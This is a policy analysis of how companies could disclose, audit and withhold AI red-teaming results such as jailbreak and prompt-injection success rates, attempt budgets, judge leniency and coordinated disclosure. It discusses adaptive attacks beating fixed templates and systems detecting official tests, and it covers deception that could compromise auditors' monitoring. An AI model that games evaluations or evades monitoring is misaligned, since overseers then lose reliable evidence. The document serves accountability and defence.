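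Even with a perfect judge, the gap alone could mislead. A model that falls from 95% to 80% has a larger gap than one that falls from 50% to 45%, but it is much safer under attack. A company should therefore publish both scores as well as the difference.

Developers could also train on some of the test. MLCommons says the 1,200 ordinary prompts come from a public dataset, but it keeps the attacks secret. MLCommons has been stricter with its main safety benchmark. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that developers get no advance access to that benchmark's prompts or judge.

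MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0, with named results and a better judge, in the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still listed version 0.5 as a draft. In February, rather than version 1.0, MLCommons (2026) published a method for classifying jailbreaks, which it stressed was not a benchmark. The method assigns each attack to exactly one category based on how the attack works. Using these categories, two companies could report how many attacks of each kind they tried and measure whether their judges make more mistakes on some kinds than on others.

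The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the revoked executive order had required to write standards for red teaming, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI. The March 2025 edition classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when they occur. Companies could use its vocabulary to describe their threat models, but the taxonomy doesn't set a test, an attempt budget or a reporting form.

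In its newer work, NIST favours tailored tests. In August 2026 it published a draft method for designing evaluations around an organisation's own aims, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This method could improve the tests companies run for themselves, but it won't make results comparable between companies.

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are working on a specification for AI red teaming, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. Its planned scope includes terminology, methods, and procedures for documenting and reporting findings. That would suit the common fields well, but the project only began in April 2025 and the specification has not been published. Its guidance is also meant to cover all types of AI system, so it will probably leave companies to set their own attack goals and attempt budgets.

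Two related documents are further along. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) explains how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI. A working group has drafted ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, which covers how to assess text-generating systems, including how to interpret and document the results. MLCommons takes part in this work and argues that putting broad international guidelines into practice requires specific, frequently updated benchmarks.

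Companies already complete an international form under the Hiroshima Process reporting framework, which the OECD runs. Its structured questions would be a convenient place to add a few fields on adversarial testing. But companies attest to their own answers, as Saeri and colleagues note, so an attack success rate reported on the form would still be unverified.

A company preparing a disclosure now could describe its threat model in NIST's terms and sort its attacks into MLCommons' categories. It would still have to decide for itself which results to include in its annual report.

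### Partnership on AI's recommendations

Partnership on AI's draft of July 2026 is about that kind of report. It is meant to help companies report on AI under the standards they already use, without creating a new standard or duty. It divides the subject into four parts that those standards have in common. The draft doesn't prescribe figures from adversarial tests, but companies could include some in each part.

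| Part | What a company would cover | Where adversarial-test fields fit |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who on the board oversees AI, what information the board receives, and how problems reach it | Whether the board sees open findings, and how serious a finding must be to reach it |
| Strategy | AI's effect on the business, revenue from high-risk uses, dependence on suppliers, and liability | The threat model for each main product, and the share of products tested, weighted by use |
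| Impact, risk and opportunity management | How the company finds and ranks risks, and who carries out audits and how often | Hours of expert work, testers' access and independence, and retests after changes |
| Metrics and targets | Measures of performance and safety, audit results, incidents and goals | Success rates with their counts, severity, open findings, time to repair, and legitimate requests refused |

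This arrangement would put the test results beside the facts needed to interpret them. A 2% success rate matters more if the product brings in half the company's revenue, or if the board has never seen the figure. Partnership on AI says that numbers are often material only with an explanation, and most of the fields above are explanations.

Companies would decide what to include by applying existing tests of materiality. Financial materiality is about the decisions of investors and lenders. Impact materiality is about effects on people, society and the environment, and matters to readers such as governments and civil society groups. Partnership on AI also tells companies to ignore any item in a standard that would not produce material information.

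Using existing materiality tests avoids an argument over a special threshold for AI and keeps trivial results out of reports. The drawback is that the company decides what is material, and only the company has seen the results. If it judges a 20% attack success rate immaterial and publishes nothing, investors may never learn that it made a decision they could question. A standard could reduce this problem by having companies say whether they tested each main product, even when they leave out the results.

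Partnership on AI says that AI metrics are "in the early stages of development" and that many effects of AI don't suit numerical measurement, so it lets companies decide which metrics are useful. That is reasonable for effects on human rights or job quality, but too cautious for adversarial testing, where testers already count attempts, successes and repairs. A company can publish those counts now, along with the test conditions, even though nobody has agreed on the best rate to calculate from them.

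Companies should be careful with targets, which belong in the fourth part. Brundage and colleagues warn that when a metric becomes a target, people work on the metric instead of the outcome. If the payment company promised to halve its attack success rate, the easiest way to do this would be to hire worse testers. A promise to repair every critical weakness within 30 days is safer if the company also reports how many it found and doesn't lower their severity ratings to meet the deadline.

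### Reporting standards that could carry the fields

None of the main sustainability reporting standards has a section on AI, but each allows for topics it doesn't list. Partnership on AI explains how AI disclosures could fit into three of them.

IFRS S1, an international standard for reporting to investors, covers sustainability-related risks and opportunities that could reasonably be expected to affect a company's cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. A company could report attacks on its AI as a separate risk or within another topic. The payment company would have a strong case for including such attacks, because a successful one costs it money directly. A developer whose model might spread political falsehoods would find it harder to show an effect on cash flow.

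The SASB Standards set out disclosure topics and metrics for 77 industries. They date from 2018 and have no AI topic. Companies that use IFRS S1 must consider them when choosing what to report, so new SASB metrics could reach many companies without a new standard. Dividing metrics by industry also suits adversarial testing, since banks could share one list of attack goals and software companies another. Of the three, SASB would probably be the best place for detailed test figures.

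The European Sustainability Reporting Standards apply both kinds of materiality. If they don't cover a material topic well enough, the company must write its own disclosure about it. A developer might therefore have to report on a model that helps people spread political falsehoods, even if this costs the developer nothing. But each company would design its own disclosure, so the figures might not be comparable. The revised standards apply from the 2027 financial year.

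The SEC doesn't require companies to follow any of these standards in their filings. A US company could still use the same definitions in its 10-K, and investors could then compare it with companies that report under the international or European rules.

### How far the climate analogy goes

Supporters of AI disclosure often cite climate reporting as a precedent. Companies used to report emissions and climate risks inconsistently, and researchers collected the reports and identified the gaps. In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures published recommendations that gave companies a common vocabulary and regulators a framework to build on. The framework later became part of mandatory international standards. Saeri and colleagues see AI risk reporting as being at the start of the same process.

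They also cite a 2021 study by Downar and colleagues of a British rule that required listed companies to include their emissions in annual reports. Emissions at these companies fell by about 8% relative to European peers. The comparison with peers makes it less likely that a general fall in emissions explains the result. The result suggests that requiring companies to publish a figure can change what they do, even if the law doesn't limit the figure.

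The analogy is limited because attack success rates are harder to compare and check than emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every factory, and if a factory's meter is poor, its emissions can still be checked against its fuel bills. An AI company that hires worse testers will report a lower attack success rate, and it has no equivalent record that would expose the difference. Emissions also do not adapt to the measurement, whereas developers can train against the test and attackers can switch to methods that it leaves out. A reported rate could easily fall by 8% while thefts increased.

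Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer parallel than factory emissions. Their software recognised official pollution tests and reduced certain emissions only during them. Regulators were measuring a well-defined quantity with a standard procedure, yet the published results were wrong for years.

MLCommons prefers to compare its benchmarks with crash tests. It says that in one large market, the share of cars with five-star safety ratings rose from almost nothing to more than 86%. Ratings can influence what manufacturers build. But attackers, unlike crash barriers, respond to better safeguards by looking for ways around them.

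Climate reporting also developed slowly. Six years passed between the task force's recommendations and the international standards of 2023, while Anthropic released its two latest generations of models ten weeks apart. A standard for adversarial testing should therefore keep the same reporting fields for several years and update the attacks much more often. The main lesson from the United Kingdom is about the duty to report, and it applies to AI only if someone checks how companies produced their figures.

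### What an auditor can check

Assurance is an independent check that reported figures are accurate and that the company produced them as described. Testers of the payment agent recorded 100 successes in 5,000 attempts, and an auditor could check this 2% rate in four ways.

The auditor compares the published figures with the test logs, the contracts with outside testers and the list of repairs. Guidelines from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, include similar steps for auditors of AI model providers. These auditors confirm that outside assessments happen at least once a year and cover the right systems, and they check whether the company fixed problems from earlier audits.

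**Sampling.** An auditor can't read every attempt but can reassess a random sample. Suppose the company wrongly recorded 50 successful attacks as failures, so the true success rate is 3%. An auditor who examines 100 of the 4,900 recorded failures has about a 64% chance of finding at least one error. With 300, the chance is about 96%. Sampling the log can't reveal deleted attempts, so the auditor should also compare the number of logged attempts with computing records and testers' invoices.

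**Reruns.** The auditor picks 500 of the 5,000 attempts at random and repeats them. About ten should succeed. The exact number will vary because AI models don't always respond the same way, but 20 or more successes would occur by chance in fewer than one in 200 audits. If that happened, the auditor would ask whether the product had changed or the company had miscounted.

These measures are of little use if the company gives the auditor a safer version of its system than its customers receive. Brundage and colleagues propose using statistical "signatures" to compare the behaviour of the audited model with that of the model in use. The auditor must also check the filters, tools and permissions around the model.

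Auditors should also state when their conclusions expire. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and to lapse when one of them changes significantly. If the payment agent gains the ability to change suppliers' bank details, for example, the auditor's conclusion about it should lapse.

### Levels of audit

"Independently audited" can describe a few weeks of limited testing or years of unrestricted access. Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show the difference. Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits. The paper's cost estimates are rough and date from January 2026.

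| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and some internal information | Glaring gaps in policies and basic failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | At least several months; samples of logs, internal documents and staff interviews | Carelessness and selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
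| 3: high | Several years; full access to models and company records | Most concealment and major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden projects | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

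At Level 1, auditors accept most of the company's statements. They may run useful attacks of their own, but they don't normally check whether the company's published success rate is correct. At Level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the tested version is the one in use. Investors who want to rely on a company's own figures should therefore look for at least Level 2.

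Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January they thought Level 2 would be practical by mid-2026, Level 3 no earlier than early 2027, and Level 4 no earlier than late 2027. The highest levels would need technology that can show, for example, whether a company has used its computers for something it didn't report.

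A $1 million audit is a trivial expense for a company with $10 billion in annual profit, but it would take 5% of the profit of a company with $20 million. The shop with the voucher agent couldn't afford it. These prices are for audits of an AI developer's wider safety practices, so checking a few published figures should cost less. Smaller companies could start with such a check and state clearly how little it covers.

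### Who pays and who is qualified

AI evaluators now get their money from philanthropy and from the companies whose models they assess. Like commissioned testers, auditors may go easy on a company that could hire them again. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing before the 2008 crisis as an example of what can result.

The paper lists several other possible sources of funding, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer might keep the findings from investors because they would help it set prices. The paper doesn't choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work.

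AVERI's own funding shows how hard it is to avoid every tie. The Decoder reports that it had raised $7.5 million and was seeking $13 million. Its supporters include the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI, and employees of leading AI companies. Several of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that could gain business if audits became common. Their proposals may still be right, but readers should know about this interest.

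The small number of AI developers makes it harder for auditors to be independent. In other fields, rules often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Six companies have promised under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor that earned all its fees from those six in equal shares would receive about 17% from each, which exceeds both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

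There are also too few qualified people. In January, organisations that specialise in assessing frontier AI safety probably had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. METR, one of the best known, had between 21 and 50. Large accounting firms have many more auditors and know how to examine records, but most of their staff have never adversarially tested an AI model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that accounting firms and specialists work together, with one lead auditor responsible for the conclusions, and that academics receive training to join them.

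Many of the specialists have worked for AI companies or own shares in them. Excluding them all would worsen the shortage, so Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and let others take part if they disclose their holdings. They also want a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of US-listed companies. Until such a body exists, investors have to judge the auditor as well as the company.

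### A correct figure and a safe product

An auditor can confirm that 100 of 5,000 attacks succeeded without knowing whether the payment agent is safe. The testers may have missed the easiest attack, or a criminal may invent a better one later. Similarly, a financial auditor can conclude that a company's accounts are fair without promising that the company will make a profit.

To vouch for a product's safety, auditors would have to judge which attacks matter, how often they will happen and how much harm is acceptable. Auditors can help with the first question by designing their own attacks, and Brundage and colleagues want them to have that freedom. Customers, regulators and the company's board should decide how much harm is acceptable, and auditors should not decide for them by calling a product "safe" in their report.

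Certificates and labels can easily blur the distinction between good procedures and good test results. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, sets out procedures and governance but, as MLCommons (2026) notes, doesn't specify the measurements needed to show that a model's risks are acceptable. A company could be certified under it even if its models have a high attack success rate.

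To fill that gap, MLCommons is planning an assurance programme with private benchmarks, official test results and a simple risk label for non-specialists. Its backers include KPMG, Google and Microsoft. A label would be easier to use than a table of success rates, but readers would be more likely to take it as a guarantee. Google and Microsoft sell AI products that the label might cover, so MLCommons should publish who sets the grades and how.

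The safest approach is for auditors to describe exactly what they did. The payment company's auditor could write: "We repeated 500 of the company's 5,000 attempts on the version in use on 31 December, and the results were consistent with the published rate of 2%. We did not choose the attacks, and we give no opinion on whether the agent is safe."

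## What to withhold, and the risks of publishing

Even if an auditor confirms the payment company's 2% rate, the company's lawyers may advise against publishing it. Thieves can read an annual report, and so can lawyers for anyone who wants to sue the company.

### What an attacker learns from a success rate

In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), five financial associations asked the SEC to drop its cybersecurity rule and warned that detailed disclosure can give attackers a "roadmap". For example, criminals can impersonate the officers a filing names as responsible for security.

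A single success rate reveals much less. A thief can test whether the payment agent accepts manipulated invoices by sending ten of them. At least one will work 89% of the time if the true rate is 20%, and 18% of the time if it is 2%. Publishing the rate saves the thief this test and some risk of getting caught. It may also steer thieves from a company that reports 2% to one that reports 20%, which is a good reason to give the weaker company time for repairs.

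Publishing an attack success rate becomes riskier as the company breaks it down further. If attacks in Portuguese succeed ten times as often as attacks in English, an attacker who reads this knows to start with Portuguese. The company can publish the share of attempts made in each language, which shows coverage, and withhold the success rate for each language until it has closed the gap. Likewise, it should disclose that a feature is untested without naming the feature.

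Haapamäki and Sihvonen, in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, point out that a vague disclosure may be a deliberate security decision rather than a sign of poor governance. But an evasive company can write the same vague paragraph as a careful one. Readers can tell them apart more easily if each company states what kind of information it left out and why, as California already requires of large AI developers.

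### How software companies handle the problem

The software industry handles this through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately, waits for the maker to prepare a repair, and publishes the details once customers have had time to install it. A deadline discourages the maker from stalling. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days for a repair and publishes the details 30 days after the repair is released. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces that it has reported a flaw within about a week of reporting it. It names the product and the deadline but gives no technical details.

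An AI company could set similar rules for each severity class:

- **Minor weaknesses:** publish the number and a general description in the next regular report.
- **Serious weaknesses:** publish the number in the next report, and a general description after the repair or after 90 days, whichever comes first.
- **Critical weaknesses:** tell the regulator at once, and include them in the public count of serious weaknesses until the repair. A separate line reading "one critical weakness, open for 210 days" would tell thieves that a search is worthwhile.

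The routine for disclosing software flaws fits AI badly in some ways. Correcting the code usually removes a software flaw, but engineers can often only reduce a jailbreak's success rate. A company that waits for a complete repair before publishing may therefore never publish. It should decide beforehand what counts as repaired, for example a success rate below 0.1% when testers repeat the attack with the same effort. If it has not met that target by the deadline, it can publish the current success rate and keep the method secret.

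Many models may also share a weakness. In the competition with 464 testers, five families of near-identical attacks worked across several models. If the finder tells only one developer, the other models stay vulnerable, and publishing after the first repair puts them at greater risk. The finder should therefore tell every developer whose model fails the same test, and set one deadline for all of them so that the slowest can't delay publication indefinitely. Even then, developers can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

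A company can put details that are too dangerous to publish in a confidential annex for regulators. The SIFMA letter prefers this route and notes that banks already report to their supervisors in confidence. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. The annex should therefore be compulsory for the most serious findings and use the same fields as the public report.

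If companies report unfixed weaknesses to a regulator in annexes, the collection would be an attractive target for thieves, and officials might do nothing with it. Each company should at least tell the public that its annex exists and when it was last updated.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have each discovered weaknesses in widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

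*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts how the public had learned of the problem piece by piece. On 30 November Anthropic published separate research describing a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

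Neither the companies nor the government identified the affected standards or explained whether the findings broke them or only weakened the mathematical assumptions behind them, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). Without those details, people speculated online, and some feared that banks were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. If the companies and the government had published an agreed severity class on the first day, they might have prevented some of the confusion without revealing any method.

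The case also shows the limits of waiting for a repair. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027, but everyone else who uses the weak cryptography must move too. The weaknesses may not stay secret that long, because two laboratories have already found such weaknesses independently and a third could do the same.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution in disclosing such discoveries but opposes slowing the research that produces them. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

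Accounts differ on whether the government tried to slow the research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause this work and has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that by 8 December the NSA was disputing reports of a pause request. If VandeHei is right, officials can delay a product for reasons that investors never learn.

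VandeHei also reports that the private talks began in the summer, before Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November. Without the discovery dates, outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic knew by then. The weaknesses are in cryptography that everyone uses, not in Anthropic's own products, so the missing dates don't show that it hid anything material. Still, a listed company that keeps such dates from the public would be sensible to give them to the SEC in confidence.

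### Early disclosure under the SEC's cybersecurity rule

Critics of the SEC's four-day deadline for reporting material cybersecurity incidents often cite the case of MeridianLink, a listed company that sells software to banks and other lenders. In November 2023 a ransomware group called ALPHV, or BlackCat, demanded money from the company, claiming to have stolen its data. When MeridianLink apparently didn't respond, the group reported it to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack.

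A ransomware attacker filed an SEC complaint against its victim, MeridianLink, which the law firm Wiley thought was the first attempt to use the SEC's rules for extortion (*Ransomware Attacker Files SEC Complaint to Increase Pressure on Victim*, 2023). The complaint was premature because companies didn't have to report breaches under those rules until 18 December. MeridianLink confirmed the breach and said it had acted immediately to contain it (SiliconANGLE, *Ransomware attacks now come with SEC breach complaints*, 2023).

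In SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), the same five associations asked the SEC to abolish the deadline. They say that criminals have used the rule as leverage several times, and that companies have had to report attacks before they had finished investigating or repairing the damage. Commissioner Peirce warned in 2023 that disclosure could help cyber criminals (DLA Piper, *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules*, 2025). An attempt in Congress to overturn the rule failed.

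Later research is more favourable to the incident reports. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, finds that companies now disclose breaches far sooner after discovering them. The first reports are shorter and less specific than before, but companies more often discuss materiality and file follow-ups. Share prices react more strongly to 8-Ks than to other breach announcements, even after accounting for how severe the incidents were.

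The annual descriptions of cybersecurity procedures seem less useful. Haapamäki and Sihvonen analysed 3,440 of them from 2024 and found little response from investors or analysts. A company's past cyber incidents did not appear to affect how long or specific its description was. Investors may have already known the important facts, or found the text uninformative. Both studies are about companies and investors, so neither can show whether filings help attackers.

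These results support reporting specific test figures rather than describing procedures, but they don't justify a four-day deadline for test findings. Early publication could do more harm after a test than after a real attack, because perhaps only the testers and the company know about the weakness, whereas at least one criminal already knows about a weakness used in a real attack.

Deadlines can also encourage evasion. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* describes critics' concern that companies may manipulate information about an incident to delay disclosure. An AI company could similarly delay "confirming" a weakness. The 90 days should therefore start when the testers report the weakness, even if the company later disputes their finding.

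### Lawsuits and privileged testing

If a thief diverts a customer's payment, the customer can cite the published success rate as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Shareholders can compare the same figure with the chief executive's more optimistic statements. A company might respond by testing less, or by having its lawyers commission the tests in the hope of keeping the results out of court. In their petition, the associations similarly warn that compulsory disclosure of incidents may discourage staff from writing candidly to one another.

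Legal privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers made to seek or give legal advice. A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, and hiring a tester through a law firm may not be enough to protect the tester's report. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court concluded that the bank would have wanted a similar one even without the lawsuits.

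Privilege can also make it harder to fix the problems that testing finds. Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to be collaborative, with people discussing blind spots openly and without blame. That is hard if lawyers restrict who may read the findings. A company that publishes a few favourable figures from a privileged report may also lose privilege over the rest. Companies would do better to run routine tests as ordinary engineering work and claim privilege only for legal advice about them.

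Publishing an accurate rate also gives a company some legal protection, because shareholders will find it harder to argue that the company hid a weakness if its last report gave the rate and the test conditions. An internal record of the same result offers no such defence, and shareholders who sue may obtain it anyway.

Existing safe harbours help only a little. A 1995 federal law protects many forward-looking statements from private lawsuits if the company adds meaningful warnings. It may cover a statement such as "we expect to repair this weakness by June", but not last year's success rate, which is a statement about the past. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering.

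Outside testers risk prosecution, lawsuits and losing their accounts. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing a tester or closing the tester's account, and it may not cover someone who checks a chatbot for dangerous advice instead of security flaws. A developer can reduce these risks by promising not to take action against testers who follow published rules. That promise binds only the developer, so a tester who reaches another company's data is still at risk.

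### Signs that a company is managing the number

Companies may also adapt their tests to whatever they have to publish. The associations behind the SIFMA letter say that in the cybersecurity section the SEC requires in annual reports, companies' descriptions have become alike, partly because companies adopt processes that match the rule and copy their competitors' wording. The associations want the rule repealed, but Haapamäki and Sihvonen also find that competitors' practices influence what a company writes.

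Adversarial testing leaves plenty of room for this because, as Majumdar and colleagues note, the field has no agreed scope, structure or assessment criteria. The payment company's testers made 100 attempts at each of 50 goals and succeeded 100 times. Without making the agent any safer, the company could improve its figures in these ways:

| Change to the test | Effect on the published figure | What to ask for |
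|---|---|---|
| A larger denominator: 5,000 more attempts at things that never work | Success per attempt falls from 2% to 1% | Successes and attempts for each type of goal |
| A missing attempt budget: ten tries per goal instead of 100 | Success per goal falls from 80% to about 19%, if the successes were spread evenly over 40 goals | Tries per goal in both years |
| A dropped category: three goals disappear from the test | Success per attempt falls from 2% to 0.9%, if all the successes came evenly from five goals and the three were among them | A list of removed goals, and last year's rate without them |
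| A more lenient judge: it recognises 60% of real successes instead of 90% | The rate falls by a third, ignoring false alarms | The judge's error rates in both years |

Any of these changes can have an innocent explanation. For example, if the payment agent can no longer change suppliers' bank details, testers have no reason to keep testing for that. The company should then publish one year's results under both the old and new methods. But several unexplained changes that all lower the rate are a bad sign.

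### When the most careful company looks worst

A company can also look worse because it tested more thoroughly. If two companies' agents are equally robust and each independent attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, testers who make ten attempts per goal will achieve about 10% of their goals, while testers who make 100 will achieve about 63%. The board of the company that reports 63% may well question its spending on testing.

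Counts of weaknesses have the same problem. One team might find ten weaknesses in 20 hours, while another finds 60 in 400 hours. If the second team had found only six after its first 20 hours, the product it tested was probably harder to break, assuming the testers were equally skilled. Companies that test for a long time should therefore publish the running total after, say, 20, 100 and 400 hours.

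Every outcome needs a measure of effort or scale beside it, preferably on the same line so that people quote them together:

- the share of goals reached, with the number of tries per goal
- the number of weaknesses found, with the hours of expert work
- the number of open findings, with the number repaired

Some evidence suggests that investors reward companies for disclosing effort. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* finds that companies that disclosed such investments could borrow and raise equity more cheaply. It uses letters from the SEC to companies as an outside shock, which makes it less likely that the result arose because better-run companies chose to disclose more.

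Insurance Journal (2019) describes an experiment in which participants judged a company as an investment after a competitor suffered a breach. The company became less appealing on average, but the drop was smallest when it had described its cybersecurity programme both before and after the breach.

However, disclosing spending and security programmes makes a company look good. Neither study shows that investors would forgive a 63% success rate because the testers had worked hard. With paired figures, an analyst could at least defend such a company.

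### Deciding what to publish

A company can first ask whether a detail would help attackers do something they could not discover in a few easy attempts. If so, it should ask whether a fix will remove the danger and who needs the detail in the meantime.

Keeping an attack method secret doesn't justify misleading investors about the damage it could do. If a critical weakness is material, the payment company could write, "Our tests found a weakness that could affect payments by many customers. We have restricted large payments while we repair it." Investors would learn what is at stake without the company giving thieves much help in exploiting the weakness.

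| Decision | What belongs here | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | Overall success rates with counts and tries per goal; hours of expert work; test dates; who tested; changes to the method; number of weaknesses in broad severity classes | Combine classes if a small number would point to one unrepaired weakness |
| Publish after repair | General type of weakness; product affected; time to repair; success on retest; rates by language | For serious weaknesses, publish a general description after 90 days even if the repair is incomplete; keep back details that would still guide an attacker |
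| Give to regulators only | Descriptions of unrepaired critical weaknesses; results for each safeguard; weaknesses that other companies share; sensitive discovery dates | Tell the public that the annex exists, disclose any material consequences, and review the decision at least every six months |
| Withhold | Working attacks; full attack logs; unused test questions; testers' names, unless they agree to publication | Give auditors secure access, and give affected developers what they need for repairs |

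## A worked example: two disclosures compared

Company A and Company B are invented. They are about the same size, and each sells an AI agent that reads and pays customers' invoices. Company A's 10-K contains one sentence about adversarial testing: "In rigorous red teaming, 99% of attacks on our payment agent failed." A technical note on its website gives the details. Company B reports a 4% attack success rate in its 10-K and explains there how it got the figure.

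| | Company A (invented) | Company B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Headline success rate | 1% | 4% |
| Successes | 2 in 200 attempts, one with each prompt | 40 of 1,000 goals reached at the first attempt |
| 95% interval | 0.3% to 3.6% | 3.0% to 5.4% |
| Repeated attempts | Not tested | 180 of 1,000 goals reached within ten attempts (18%) |
| Origin of the attacks | Public test prompts | Held-out goals |
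| Testers | The company's own staff | Outside testers |
| Time between test and filing | 11 months | Three weeks |
| Version tested | An earlier one | The one in use |
| First-attempt retest after repairs | Not reported | 12 of 1,000 succeeded (1.2%, with an interval of 0.7% to 2.1%) |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which is more reliable than the simpler formula when successes are rare.

### Why 1% is not better than 4%

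An investor who saw only the two headline rates would probably prefer Company A. Luck is unlikely to explain its lower rate. If attacks in A's test had a 4% chance of success, two or fewer would succeed in 200 attempts about one time in 80. The sample is still small, and one more success would have raised the headline rate to 1.5%. But the main problem with the comparison is that the two companies ran very different tests.

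Company A used a fixed list of public prompts, which its engineers may have seen. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) shows that fixed jailbreak templates succeed far less often than adaptive attacks. The templates succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, with roughly 50,000 attempts on each. The strongest adaptive attacks succeeded in 5.0% to 8.8% of attempts on the three models tested, about 30 to 50 times the template rate on Opus 4.8.

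The attacker's skill can matter more than anything else in the table. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios, giving an automated attacker 200 attempts at each. The older attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. A newer one, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Both figures exclude the effect of Anthropic's extra safeguards against prompt injection. Anthropic regards the newer attacker as a stress test because it had practised on the same 40 scenarios, which real attackers can rarely do. Even so, a reader who saw only the first figure would not know that a stronger attacker could succeed so often.

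Company A's result is also old, at 11 months, and describes a version the company has since replaced. Results can change within about two months. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a 2.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts for Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, and by September the rate was 4.8%. The model had the same name, but the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the safeguards used in the test had changed too. Public tests become outdated especially fast. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an October paper on the successor to MLCommons' draft benchmark, cites an assessment that gave most public benchmarks almost no credit for longevity.

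In-house testing is a smaller concern. A's staff may be excellent testers, and Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Opus 5 itself. But A's staff also decided what counted as a success, so readers need to know the rule they used.

Company A's agent may still be the safer product, but the 1% is hardly evidence of that. Company B's 4% is more useful because it comes from testing the product customers had three weeks before the filing, against attacks the company hadn't prepared for.

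Real disclosures sometimes put a reassuring headline above less reassuring details. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic had reported a decline in Mythos 5's resistance to prompt injection, but quietly, beneath a more positive summary. It also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. An analyst should therefore read A's technical note before using its headline.

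### What B's ten-attempt figure adds

Company B's testers reached 40 goals on the first attempt and another 140 in the next nine. A thief who can keep sending invoices therefore has a much better chance of success than the 4% headline rate.

The 18% also contains information about how the weaknesses are spread. It is well below the 34% that independent attempts at equally vulnerable goals would give, so some goals are probably much harder than others. But it doesn't show what would happen after 100 attempts, because at least two quite different patterns fit B's results:

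- About a fifth of the goals are vulnerable, each attempt at them succeeds about one time in five, and the rest are impossible. The rate then levels off at about 20%.
- The chance of success varies smoothly from nearly zero for most goals to quite high for a few. The rate then reaches about 37% after 100 attempts and keeps rising.

The second estimate uses a model from *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the differences between goals with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Using 100 attempts at each goal, the model predicted success within 1,000 attempts with an average error of no more than two percentage points. Company B has published only two points on its curve, too few to choose between the patterns. Publishing the number of successes at each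 goal would help a good deal.

Company A published only a single-attempt rate. Its agent could look better than Company B's at one attempt and worse at ten, and investors could not tell from the disclosure. Feng and colleagues saw such a reversal between two methods of attacking the same model. The method with the lower success rate at one attempt had the higher rate by 15 attempts.

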